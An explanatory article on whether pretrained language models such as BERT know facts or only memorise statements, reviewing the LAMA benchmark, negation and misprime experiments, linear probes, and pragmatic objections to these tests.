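# Memorised statements and truth-tracking in pretrained language models

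## What does it mean to say that a language model knows a fact?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. Developers train a neural network to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large body of text, adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. They never give it a list of facts, yet the trained model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and it will do as well with thousands of other names and places. Since 2019 researchers have disagreed about how to describe this. Some say the model has acquired factual knowledge from text. Others say it has acquired a stock of statements and word associations, most of them true because people mostly write true things, and that nothing inside it responds to whether a given statement is true. If the second view is right, a model's correct answers are a poor guide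 to what it will produce when the wording changes, or when the statement people usually write is false.

### Predicting words

Suppose the word "Florence" is hidden in the sentence "Dante was born in Florence in 1265". To use invented figures, a model might give "Florence" a probability of 0.55, "Italy" 0.15 and "Rome" 0.10, and spread the remaining 0.20 over every other word in its vocabulary. The training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word in the original text. Here the penalty is −ln 0.55, or about 0.6. If the model had given "Florence" only 0.05, the penalty would have been about 3.0. The procedure then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. The calculation does not depend on whether the sentence is true. If the text had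 read "Dante was born in Pisa", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "Pisa".

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the Google model of that name to predict hidden words, a task called masked-word prediction. They hid 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books, and BERT could use the text on both sides of each gap to fill it. The task resembles the cloze test, a fill-in-the-gap exercise from 1953. A cloze question is a sentence with a gap for the model to fill, such as "Dante was born in ____".

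The GPT models, and nearly all of today's chat systems, learn by next-word prediction instead. They have only the words to the left, so the model must continue "Dante was born in" without the help of "1265". Multiplying the successive word probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, its string probability:

p(w₁, w₂, w₃, …) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × …

String probability is a poor measure of a model's confidence that a sentence is true. A long true sentence will usually score below a short false one because its probability is the product of more token probabilities. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) count a model as believing a claim only if it has high confidence in that claim relative to its rivals, here Florence relative to Rome, Naples and the other cities.

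### Base models and post-training

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict words in bulk text. A base model has gone through pretraining and no further training. Pretraining rewards likely continuations, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that a likely continuation can be a wrong answer. Textbooks include worked mistakes on purpose, so a base model that continues a text of the form "Question: … Answer:" may produce an error followed by an explanation of it. This would be a good prediction of how such a page continues.

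Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions paired with good responses, on human preferences between responses, or with rewards for correct answers. Chan and colleagues hold that correctness becomes a fair measure of a model only at this stage. But their argument is about what training rewards, which does not settle what a network has to learn to earn the reward. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make this point in *Understanding Large Language Models*, in reply to people who infer from the simplicity of the training objective that a model can only have memorised patterns. So it still makes sense to ask what a base model has learned about the world, and the tests that began the dispute used base models, including BERT.

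### Hidden states and linear probes

Researchers can also look inside the network. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates using the surrounding words. In the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers, each hidden state has 1,024 numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to detect some property. To probe for truth, they feed the model many statements labelled true or false, record the hidden state h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. They then test the probe on new statements. High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information from the hidden states, but not that the model relies on it when it produces an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats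 this caution in its review of the method.

What a probe can extract from a model can differ widely from what the model outputs. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is fully public, so they could check which facts had appeared in it. For rare facts, they report 84% for their probes of the hidden states and 54% for the models' answers. Whether such a model "knows" the rare facts depends on which of the two measurements one uses.

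### The LAMA test

The best-known attempt to define "knows" precisely is based only on a model's output. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, started with knowledge bases, databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They defined a pretrained model as knowing such a fact if it correctly predicts the hidden object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. They called their test LAMA, for Language Model Analysis.

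To build the test, the researchers wrote one template by hand for each database relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", then filled in the subject and hid the object. T-REx supplied about 34,000 facts across 41 relations from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Google-RE supplied places and dates of birth and places of death. ConceptNet supplied common-sense statements, such as "Ravens can fly", for which the researchers hid a word in an existing sentence. They also reworded 305 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, as statements with a missing word. Each model ranked a shared list of about 21,000 words, and an answer counted as correct only if the hidden word came first. When a question had several valid answers, the researchers removed the other valid ones from the ranking. They left out every fact whose object was longer than one token.

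| Source of facts | Number of facts | BERT-large (% correct) | Same answer every time (% correct, at best) | Purpose-built system (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 | none |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | not given | 37.5 |

The purpose-built system for Google-RE and T-REx was a program that extracts triples from sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to contain the facts, and generous help in matching names. BERT had no such help and no training for the task, but it did as well or slightly better. On relations with exactly one answer, such as "capital of", it reached 74.5%. From this they concluded that models trained on ever larger bodies of text "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases". This is attractive because nobody has to design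 a database or label any data, and users can ask about any relation.

A program that ignored the subject and gave one well-chosen answer per relation could have scored 22.0% on T-REx. On relations where a subject can have many objects and an object many subjects, BERT-large scored 24.3%, only slightly above the fixed answer, which again scored 22.0%. Success also rose with how often the object appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT's good results might not come about "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects.

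"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" argues that its LAMA benchmark gives a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different prompt template might have drawn out facts that the one used missed. That holds only if every correct completion counts as knowledge.

### What can lie behind a correct answer

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, give an example that shows the difficulty. When they had BERT-large complete "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ____", it ranked Moscow first at about 30%, followed by Kiev at 20% and Odessa at 8%. Moscow is right, and LAMA would record a known fact. But BERT may have met the sentence in Wikipedia and stored it. It may have stored only a link between the name, or names of that sort, and Moscow. Or it may have some internal state that responds to whether the claim is true. These would behave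 differently if one altered the question:

| What produces "Moscow" | Negation: "Alexine was not born in the city of ____" | Rewording: "The birthplace of Alexine is the city of ____" | False context: "Kiev? Alexine was born in the city of ____" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised sentence | Probably still "Moscow", as the closest stored sentence is the positive one | Fails as the wording moves away from the original | "Moscow", as the original words are all in place |
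| An association between name and city | "Moscow", as "not" leaves the link untouched | "Moscow" | A strong pull towards "Kiev" |
| A state that responds to truth | "Moscow" falls far down the list | "Moscow" | "Moscow" |

Rewording a prompt does not distinguish an association from a response to truth, because both can give the same answer across phrasings. Consistency is therefore worth having but is not enough to show that a model knows a fact. *KScope* (2025), a later test of what models know, scores consistency and correctness separately and has a category for models that give the same wrong answer throughout. Adding "not" should make "Moscow" less likely only if the model is responding to truth. In Alexine's case, BERT-large kept "Moscow" after "not" was added and switched to "Kiev" after "Kiev?" was added, as we would expect from an association. However, this is only one name, a network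 may well contain some mixture of the three, and a model might have the fact but mishandle the word "not".

A language model can answer a question correctly without having stored the fact. Ye and colleagues collected questions about events later than OLMo 2's release cutoff. They gave three models eleven attempts each to answer every question in their own words, and discarded any question that a model got right even once. When they asked the remaining questions as multiple choice, the largest model still picked the right option about 44% of the time. It scored 80% or more on material from its training text, so exposure clearly matters. Guessing is harder on LAMA, which does not offer a short list of options, but the fixed-answer scores show that it can still produce correct answers there.

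### Truth-tracking

A stock example from philosophy illustrates what the sceptic finds missing. A clock stopped at ten past four some days ago. A woman who does not know this looks at it at ten past four and forms a true belief about the time. She has an ordinary reason for her belief, but the clock would have shown ten past four whatever the time was.

To track the truth of a claim is to hold it because it is true, so that one would not hold it if it were false, and would still hold it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. The woman's belief fails the first half of this. A model that gives Moscow as Alexine's birthplace in one phrasing and Kiev in another fails the second half. To "hold" a claim, for a model, means here that it favours the claim over the alternatives, which carries no suggestion that it has beliefs in the way a person does. (Philosophers disagree over whether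 tracking of this kind is necessary for knowledge, or enough for it.)

The phrase "if it were false" can mean two things for a language model. It can refer to a world where the facts were different. Had Alexine been born in Kiev, his biographers would presumably have written "Kiev", and pretraining would have made the model more likely to produce "Kiev". In this sense, even a memorised sentence tracks the truth indirectly. The phrase can also refer to a false claim presented to the trained model in the actual world. A model that tracks truth in this second sense will respond differently to false claims than to true ones. A model could track truth in the first sense but not the second, because the first kind of tracking can come entirely from the accuracy of the people who wrote its training text.

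Researchers can test a trained model on true and false claims. Kassner and Schütze did this with BERT, and they argue that its inability to tell true from false after pretraining is "a serious impediment to accurately handling factual knowledge".

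## Do pretrained models tell a statement from its negation?

Kassner and Schütze reached that conclusion through three experiments. They inserted "not" into LAMA's questions, placed a misleading word in front of the questions, and trained a new copy of BERT on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. In the same year, Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT a much smaller negation test from psychology and got a starker result. The models in these studies date from 2018 and early 2019, and even BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, is far smaller than current systems. Later researchers built on both studies, which *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) calls pioneering.

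### Inserting "not"

Kassner and Schütze negated 42,867 LAMA questions. They produced tens of thousands of these by editing a few dozen templates by hand, changing "[Subject] was born in ____" to "[subject] was not born in ____", for example. They also negated the SQuAD questions by hand. For ConceptNet, whose statements follow no template, they kept only the quarter that were easy to negate, namely those with at most four tokens or a stock phrase such as "is a type of". They tested five models on the original and negated questions: BERT-base, BERT-large, two versions of ELMo (a 2018 model built on an older kind of network) and Transformer-XL, which predicts the next word.

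They assumed that the right answer to a question cannot also be right for its negation, so a model that understands "not" should make different predictions for the two. They measured the difference in two ways. Overlap is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the same word first both times. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the whole ranking. If d is the number of places a word moves between the two rankings, and n is the number of words, then

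ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. The table gives ρ multiplied by 100. In T-REx, "1-1" marks relations such as "capital of", where each subject has one object and each object has one subject. In "N-1" relations many subjects share an object, and in "N-M" relations a subject can also have several objects.

| Source | Questions | BERT-large, ρ × 100 | BERT-large, same top word (%) | Larger ELMo, same top word (%) |
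|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, place of birth | 2,937 | 88.3 | 20.1 | 22.9 |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 1,825 | 56.8 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 765 | 87.0 | 13.2 | 80.7 |
| T-REx, 1-1 | 937 | 47.2 | 22.7 | 56.5 |
| T-REx, N-1 | 20,006 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 89.4 |
| T-REx, N-M | 13,096 | 88.9 | 54.2 | 80.5 |
| ConceptNet | 2,996 | 88.6 | 31.3 | 53.5 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 86.5 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

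Kassner and Schütze concluded that all five models distinguish positive from negative sentences poorly, and that BERT does so least badly. This is hard to dispute for ELMo. The overlap figures are weaker evidence against BERT-large, since its top word changed in more than half of the pairs from every source but one. However, the new word isn't always better. The overlap for dates of birth is almost zero because people rarely write that someone was not born in a given year, and BERT's answers there were often nonsense. Repeating the same word can also be harmless, because BERT-large answered about two thirds of the original T-REx questions wrongly, and putting "not" in front of a wrong answer makes a true sentence. Later work avoids this problem by comparing the model's answer with the fact. For example, *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) counts any word except the original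 correct answer as a success, and *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) reports an error rate instead of overlap.

Rank correlation has a different weakness, which is that it mostly reflects thousands of words that were never serious candidates. Suppose that the ranking covers all of LAMA's roughly 21,000 words, and that after "not" the word "fly" drops from first place to last while every other word moves up by one. ρ would still be about 0.9997. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that a high ρ showed that the answer had stayed the same, and Kassner and Schütze ran a check. For each question that BERT-large had answered correctly, they picked another question with the same template and a different answer, such as Newton's birthplace in place of Einstein's, and computed ρ between the two. These correlations were significantly lower than those between a question and its negation. So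 "not" generally changed BERT's ranking less than a change of subject did, which is good evidence that it had too little effect. The check failed for 1-1 relations and dates of birth, the two sources on which BERT-large's ρ between a question and its negation was lowest.

Individual answers from BERT-large make the failure easier to see. The percentages below come from the rounded log probabilities in the paper.

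| Question | Top answer | Top answer with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can ____ | fly (61%) | fly (74%) |
| Platonism is named after ____ | Plato (22%) | Plato (79%) |
| A beagle is a type of ____ | dog (90%) | dog (82%) |
| Quran is a ____ text | religious (37%) | religious (33%) |
| Lexus is owned by ____ | Toyota (25%) | Ferrari (37%) |
| Isaac's chains are made out of ____ | silver (15%) | iron (30%) |

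BERT sometimes completed negated statements well. It produced "Lexus is not owned by Ferrari", which is true, and it completed "The capital of X is not ____" with words such as "known" and "listed", much as a person might. Kassner and Schütze note that probabilities were generally somewhat lower after "not", but that no cut-off would separate the valid positive answers from the invalid negative ones. BERT gave the false statement "Platonism is not named after Plato" three times the probability it gave the true statement "Lexus is owned by Toyota", so any cut-off that accepted the true statement would also accept the false one.

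### Choosing between a true word and a false one

Overlap and rank correlation show whether a model's predictions changed, but not whether they became true. Ettinger tested for truth directly. She took 18 nouns and nine categories from a 1983 psychology experiment and built 72 short sentences, four for each noun, such as "A robin is a bird", "A robin is a tree", "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". She then checked whether BERT gave the higher probability to the word that made the sentence true. The original experiment had recorded a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word and reflects how expected the word was. At that point, people expected "bird" more than "tree" even after "A robin is not a". Ettinger chose these sentences because they separate a quick association from an answer that uses the whole sentence.

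She added 64 items from a 2008 study comparing natural uses of negation, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", with less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad".

| Sentences | BERT-base, true word preferred (%) | BERT-large, true word preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 100 | 100 |
| Simple, negated | 0 | 0 |
| Natural, affirmative | 62.5 | 75 |
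| Natural, negated | 87.5 | 100 |
| Less natural, affirmative | 75 | 75 |
| Less natural, negated | 0 | 0 |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the simple sentences. BERT scored 100% on the affirmative ones and 0% on the negated ones, as would a model that had learned the categories perfectly but ignored "not". BERT had indeed learned the categories well. For every affirmative sentence, the right category was among its top five predictions, and when it wasn't the top one, BERT had always repeated the noun instead, as in "A daisy is a daisy".

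The natural sentences complicate this, because BERT-large chose the true word in all of the negated ones. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself explains the success and thinks it more likely that such sentences are common in the training text. She argues that a language model learns whatever cues best predict the next word, and that "not" is often a poor cue because so many words could follow "A robin is not a". BERT did better on the natural sentences with "not" than without it, which fits this explanation better than the idea that it was processing the meaning of "not", since phrases like "isn't very easy" may have been common in its training text. Its top five predictions after "quitting isn't very" also included both "easy" and "difficult".

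Ettinger warned against drawing strong conclusions from such small sets. The 18 simple negated sentences all share one form, and the natural and less natural scores come from only 16 sentence frames. Chance is a smaller concern, since a model choosing at random would get all 18 sentences wrong only about once in 262,000 tries.

In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) made two larger versions of the robin set, each with about 1,500 sentences. They built one from templates and the other from GPT-3 output that they cleaned by hand. They then recorded how often a model's top word changed when they added "not". For BERT-large, it changed in 33.3% of the original pairs, 53.5% of the template pairs and 40.3% of the GPT-3 pairs, and they suggest that small test sets had skewed the earlier findings. This is a fair correction to the idea that BERT ignores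 "not" altogether, but it does not overturn Ettinger's result, because the top word can change without making the sentence true. BERT-large kept its top word in 46.5% of the template pairs, close to the 45.0% for N-1 relations in T-REx in the LAMA experiment. Shivagunde and colleagues also put the statistical power of the original set at 0.01, but that figure is for telling the two best models apart on affirmative sentences, so it has no bearing on BERT's score of zero.

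The score of zero seems to be peculiar to BERT. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave Ettinger's tests to 17 models from six families. Outside BERT, only DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to reproduce BERT's predictions, scored zero on the simple negated sentences. RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT and also learned by predicting hidden words, though from ten times as much text. It did respond to negation, so training on hidden words does not always lead to a score of zero. Models from the same years still did badly on a test from *oLMpics* (2019), in which they had to choose between "not" and "really" in sentences such as "It was ____ a fracture, it was really a break". Lialin and colleagues tried GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on it in several sizes, without further training, and all of them performed close to chance.

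### Placing a wrong answer before the question

A model that tracks the truth should also keep its answer when nothing relevant has changed. Kassner and Schütze tested for this by adding a word that no human reader would take as information. Psychologists call it priming when one word influences a person's response to the next, so they called their misleading words misprimes. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, about 11,000 of them, and put a word and a question mark in front of each. There were four versions:

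- A: a random word. "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ____."
- B: a correct answer to a different question about the same relation. "Somalia? Munich is located in ____."
- C: a wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked high for this very question, though with a probability at least 30% below that of the right answer. "Prussia? Munich is located in ____."
- D: the same word as in C, followed by 20 neutral sentences such as "This is great" and "Good to know", and only then the question.

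BERT-large starts at 100% on these questions, so the drop in the table is the percentage of its correct answers that it lost.

| Source | Questions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, N-1 | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, N-M | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| T-REx, 1-1 | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Google-RE, place of birth | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
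| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 88 | 14.8 | 47.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| SQuAD | 51 | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 25 | 72.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 88.0 |

On N-1 relations, BERT-large lost 22.1 points after a random word and 59.9 after a plausible wrong answer. The losses on Google-RE were near-total, but they come from fewer than 500 questions, and T-REx supplies 94% of all the questions. Weighting each source by its number of questions gives an average loss of about 23% for version A, 60% for C and 44% for D. The 20 neutral sentences therefore helped somewhat, more than the paper's discussion suggests, but a single irrelevant word at that distance still eliminated over two fifths of the correct answers.

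The gap between A and C matters more than the size of either. BERT usually coped with "Dinosaurs?" at the start of a sentence but failed when the opening word was a candidate answer, so strange input alone doesn't explain the failures. After "Talk?", it completed "Birds can ____" by giving "talk" a probability of about 82% and "fly" 8%. A more ordinary sentence can have the same effect. Given "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ____", BERT answered "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

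Kassner and Schütze take this as a sign that BERT may not have learned knowledge at all, and that it mainly matches the current text against similar sentences from training and words it has just seen. This is a reasonable explanation for the answers BERT lost, but the ones it kept in version C, about 40% of the total, are harder to interpret. For instance, BERT still described the Quran as a religious text after "Secular?". A strong association, a well-memorised sentence or a real response to truth could each produce this, and the misprime results don't show which one did.

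### Training BERT on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences

People write far fewer negative sentences than positive ones, and Kassner and Schütze suspected that this partly explained BERT's failure. To test this, they trained BERT-base from scratch on a corpus without the imbalance. It contained only true sentences about 200 invented subjects, which were divided into ten groups of 20. The sentences used ten pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad", and each group had its own set of correct adjectives. If "good" was correct for a group, then "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true of every subject x in it.

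BERT was trained on all the positive and negative sentences for 70% of the subjects (140). For the remaining 30%, it was trained on only one kind, and the researchers kept the other kind for the test. After training on "x is good", BERT had to complete "x is not ____" with "bad" or another adjective that made the sentence true. It could generalise from the 140 subjects and from the other members of x's own group.

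BERT's accuracy was about 0.9 on sentences it had seen, whether positive or negative, so it could memorise negative facts. On unseen sentences, the paper's main results give an accuracy of 0.2, but its appendix says accuracy levelled off at around 0.5. Guessing would also achieve 0.5, since half of the adjectives are right for any subject. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean that BERT had learned nothing that carried over to new sentences, whereas 0.2, which is well below chance, would suggest that it was completing "x is not ____" with adjectives it had seen after "x is", the same mistake it made with birds. In either case, BERT did not learn to infer "x is not bad" from "x is good".

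The researchers then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a specific task) to label whole sentences as true or false. They made the false sentences by adding "not" to true ones or removing it from them. After this training, BERT's accuracy on unseen sentences was 1.0.

Kassner and Schütze base their conclusion about pretraining on this contrast. BERT's perfect score after fine-tuning makes it unlikely that the network is unable to represent negation or that the corpus was too small to learn it from. Because the corpus was balanced, a shortage of negative sentences cannot fully explain the failure either. They attribute it to the task of predicting hidden words, which they argue pushes a model to fill each gap by analogy with the most similar sentences in its training text. The sentence most similar to "x is not ____" is often "x is ____", which supplies the wrong word.

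The contrast is not quite clean, because fine-tuning gave BERT false sentences marked as false, which pretraining never does, and also replaced a choice among many words with a choice between two labels. The experiment shows that labels were enough to teach negation on this corpus and that word prediction was not, but it doesn't show that word prediction would also fail on ordinary text. The corpus was artificial, with a vocabulary of 349 tokens and only two sentence forms. In real writing, people usually deny something for a reason, and the surrounding text often gives the correct alternative or explains the mistake. A model could learn what "not" does from such passages, but the artificial corpus had none.

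In a follow-up from the same group, *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) again trained BERT from scratch on invented facts, this time with 5,000 subjects. One of the rules it could learn was that having an attribute means not having the opposite one, so if Jupiter is big, it is not small. With 1,000 attributes, BERT applied the rule correctly to only 20.54% of unseen facts. With 125 attributes, it saw each pair of opposites more often and applied the rule correctly to 91%. Pretraining alone can therefore teach a model to handle some negated sentences it has never seen. BERT had failed on the earlier corpus even though it contained only 20 adjectives, perhaps because 200 subjects gave it too few examples of the rule. Kassner and colleagues acknowledge that corpora built around a single rule leave out other information that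 might help a model learn it, and that they did not study larger models or corpora.

Kassner and colleagues also checked what BERT had learned when it succeeded. They added attributes that had no opposites, trained BERT on random facts about them, and then inserted or removed "not" in those facts. In 38% of cases BERT predicted the same attribute with and without "not", although it still handled the pairs of opposites correctly. They concluded that BERT had learned which words go together across "is" and "is not", and that it had no general concept of negation to apply to attributes without opposites.

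## Does failing at negation show that a model lacks the fact?

A model with no general concept of negation might still have learned that birds can fly. To argue that it has not, a sceptic needs something like these steps:

1. To know that birds can fly, a model must treat "birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" differently, accepting one and rejecting the other.
2. The words that a model puts in a gap show which statements it accepts.
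3. BERT puts "fly" in the gap after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot".
4. Therefore BERT does not know that birds can fly.

Kassner and Schütze's only claim about negation was that it gets in the way of handling facts accurately. They never said outright that a model lacks a fact if it fails at negation, but that stronger conclusion is the one that would invalidate LAMA's test, which counts a fact as known when a model completes "Birds can" with "fly".

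Premise 3 is true of birds but not of many other facts, since BERT-large changed its top word in more than half of the pairs from most sources. The argument therefore has to be applied one fact at a time. The main dispute is over premises 1 and 2.

### Countless true answers

"Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ____" has one true answer, but any other city makes its negation true. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) point out in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that this makes a model's top word a poor guide to how it handles "not". Suppose a model gives Moscow, his actual birthplace, 10% after "not" and spreads the other 90% evenly over 900 cities. Moscow still comes first, because each of the others gets only 0.1%, even though 90% of the probability is on true answers.

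BERT-large's predictions don't look like this. It gave "fly" about 74% after "Birds cannot", which leaves 26% for everything that birds cannot do. For Alexine, it gave Moscow about 30% both with and without "not", whereas a model that was sensitive to the "not" should have moved some of that probability to other cities. Ettinger also avoided most of the problem by comparing one true word with one false one, and BERT still gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

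The objection is stronger, however, when it is about how strange "A robin is not a tree" is to write. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, make this case using pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean and what it is appropriate to say. They argue that isolated sentences are a bad test of negation because a sentence like "Birds cannot fly" can appear in many settings. Someone might say it while looking at an ostrich, it might be a wrong option in an exam, or the next speaker might reject it. People judge it false because they read it as if it came from a biology lesson. On this view, BERT may understand "not" and fail only to work out which setting the tester has in mind.

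Experiments on people give this some support. In the 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues behind Ettinger's robin sentences, readers also expected the false word at first. *Dogs Cannot Bark* reports that they had less than a second to judge each sentence. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, review several later experiments with similar results. In one, the researchers moved the negation to the front ("It is not true that zebras are stripy") to give readers more time to process it, but this did not help. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* reports that people respond faster to false negative sentences than to true ones even when they are not asked to judge truth, for example when they have to say whether a picture shows the objects in the sentence.

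The pattern changes when a negative sentence denies something plausible. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), the source of Ettinger's natural sentences, tested negatives such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous". Words that made these sentences false produced a larger N400 (the brain response to unexpected words) than words that made them true, as they did in affirmative sentences. When the negative denied something nobody would have thought, as in "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", true and false versions produced similar responses. Haase and colleagues tested denials of plausible claims without any context, such as "George Clooney is not a singer". They found a trend in the same direction as Fischler's, but it was not statistically significant.

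All of these readers know that a robin is a bird, so a fast response that ignores "not" is compatible with knowledge. Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it covers every response a system makes. But when people have a moment longer, they reject "A robin is not a bird", whereas BERT's word probabilities are its final output on the test. The human results leave open the possibility that BERT has the fact as well as an association, but they are not evidence that it does.

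### Supplying the context

Gubelmann and Handschuh tested their explanation by giving models the missing context. A typical item reads "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ____." A model that answers "sail" contradicts the previous sentence, whatever the setting. The researchers chose verbs that each model already rated as likely for a person with that name and job, so a model that ignored "not" would be likely to repeat them. Their best model, a version of RoBERTa-large that they had trained further on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb in about 8% of the negative items and 52% of the positive ones. They concluded that this model understands negation and that earlier tests had mostly measured models' failure to identify a context.

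Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that the positive and negative items differed in more than negation. The positive items had "tries to sail as often as possible" where the negative ones had "doesn't like to sail". Small differences in wording also had large effects. When the second sentence contained "really does like to", BERT-large repeated the excluded verb 96.3% of the time. The scoring was also flawed, because a model got credit for avoiding a verb after "not" even if it would have avoided the same verb without it.

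They built a stricter test to fix both faults. Each item starts from a text such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ____". They kept only texts where the model filled the blank with the verb from the first sentence, here "smoke", and then made one small change at a time. The table gives the percentage of items in which the model stopped repeating the verb.

| Change to the text | Should the model drop the verb? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
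|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She isn't happy to ____" | Yes | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "who doesn't like to smoke" | Yes | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Both of these | No | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "She is very happy to ____" | No | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base changed its answer more often for "very" than for "not". BERT-large changed its answer about as often for "very" as for "isn't", so its 44.7% result is poor evidence that it understood the negation. RoBERTa-large did clearly better. It also passed a check in which the second sentence was about a different person, so the negation no longer ruled out repeating the verb. But it still repeated the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of items, and it dropped the verb in 43.5% of items where both sentences were negative and repeating it would have been natural.

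BERT ignored "not" even with the context in place, which weakens both the pragmatic defence of BERT and the argument that it lacks the fact. Jessica is invented, and the previous sentence gives all the information the model needs about her. If BERT ignores "not" there too, it would produce "Birds cannot fly" whether or not it had learned that birds can fly. Kletz and colleagues also raise the possibility that a stored fact is sometimes strong enough to override the negation, in which case the false answer would be a sign that the model has the fact.

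### Word probabilities and confidence

Premise 2 assumes that when a model gives "fly" a high probability, it is confident that the resulting sentence is true. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a claim a credence. Coherent credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, so someone who is 61% confident that birds can fly should be 39% confident that they cannot.

For "fly", Kassner and Schütze report log probabilities of −0.5 after "Birds can" and −0.3 after "Birds cannot". Read as natural logarithms, these convert to

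e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74

which sum to 1.35. As credences they would be incoherent. But they answer two separate questions, namely how often "fly" comes next when a text has "Birds can" and how often it comes next when a text has "Birds cannot". Each figure must sum to 1 with the probabilities of the other words that could fill the same gap, such as "sing" and "talk". Nothing requires the two figures for "fly" to sum to 1 with each other.

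To compare the two whole sentences, one also needs to know how common each opening is. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that people write "Birds can" 100 times for every time they write "Birds cannot". Then

p("Birds can fly") / p("Birds cannot fly") = (0.61 / 0.74) × 100 ≈ 82

A model could therefore have the same two figures as BERT and still assign the true sentence 82 times the probability of the false one. Even a perfect predictor of English that contained every fact about birds might assign "fly" a probability of 74% after "Birds cannot", if most people who write that phrase are writing about penguins, chicks or birds with broken wings.

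Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, show that the same word can come first in both gaps even when "not" changes the answer for every individual. Their example uses the phrase "the boy", which refers to different boys in different texts. Suppose half of the texts are about boy A and half about boy B, with these invented probabilities:

| Sentence | fruits | vegetables | meat |
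|---|---|---|---|
| Boy A likes to eat ____ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Boy B likes to eat ____ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "The boy likes to eat ____" (average) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Boy A does not like to eat ____ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Boy B does not like to eat ____ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "The boy does not like to eat ____" (average) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Adding "not" changes the top word from "meat" to "fruits" for boy A, and from "fruits" to "vegetables" for boy B. A model that cannot distinguish which boy a text is about should predict "fruits" with 40% probability, with or without "not". Singh and colleagues suspect that such cases in training text make it harder for a model to learn when "not" should change its answer.

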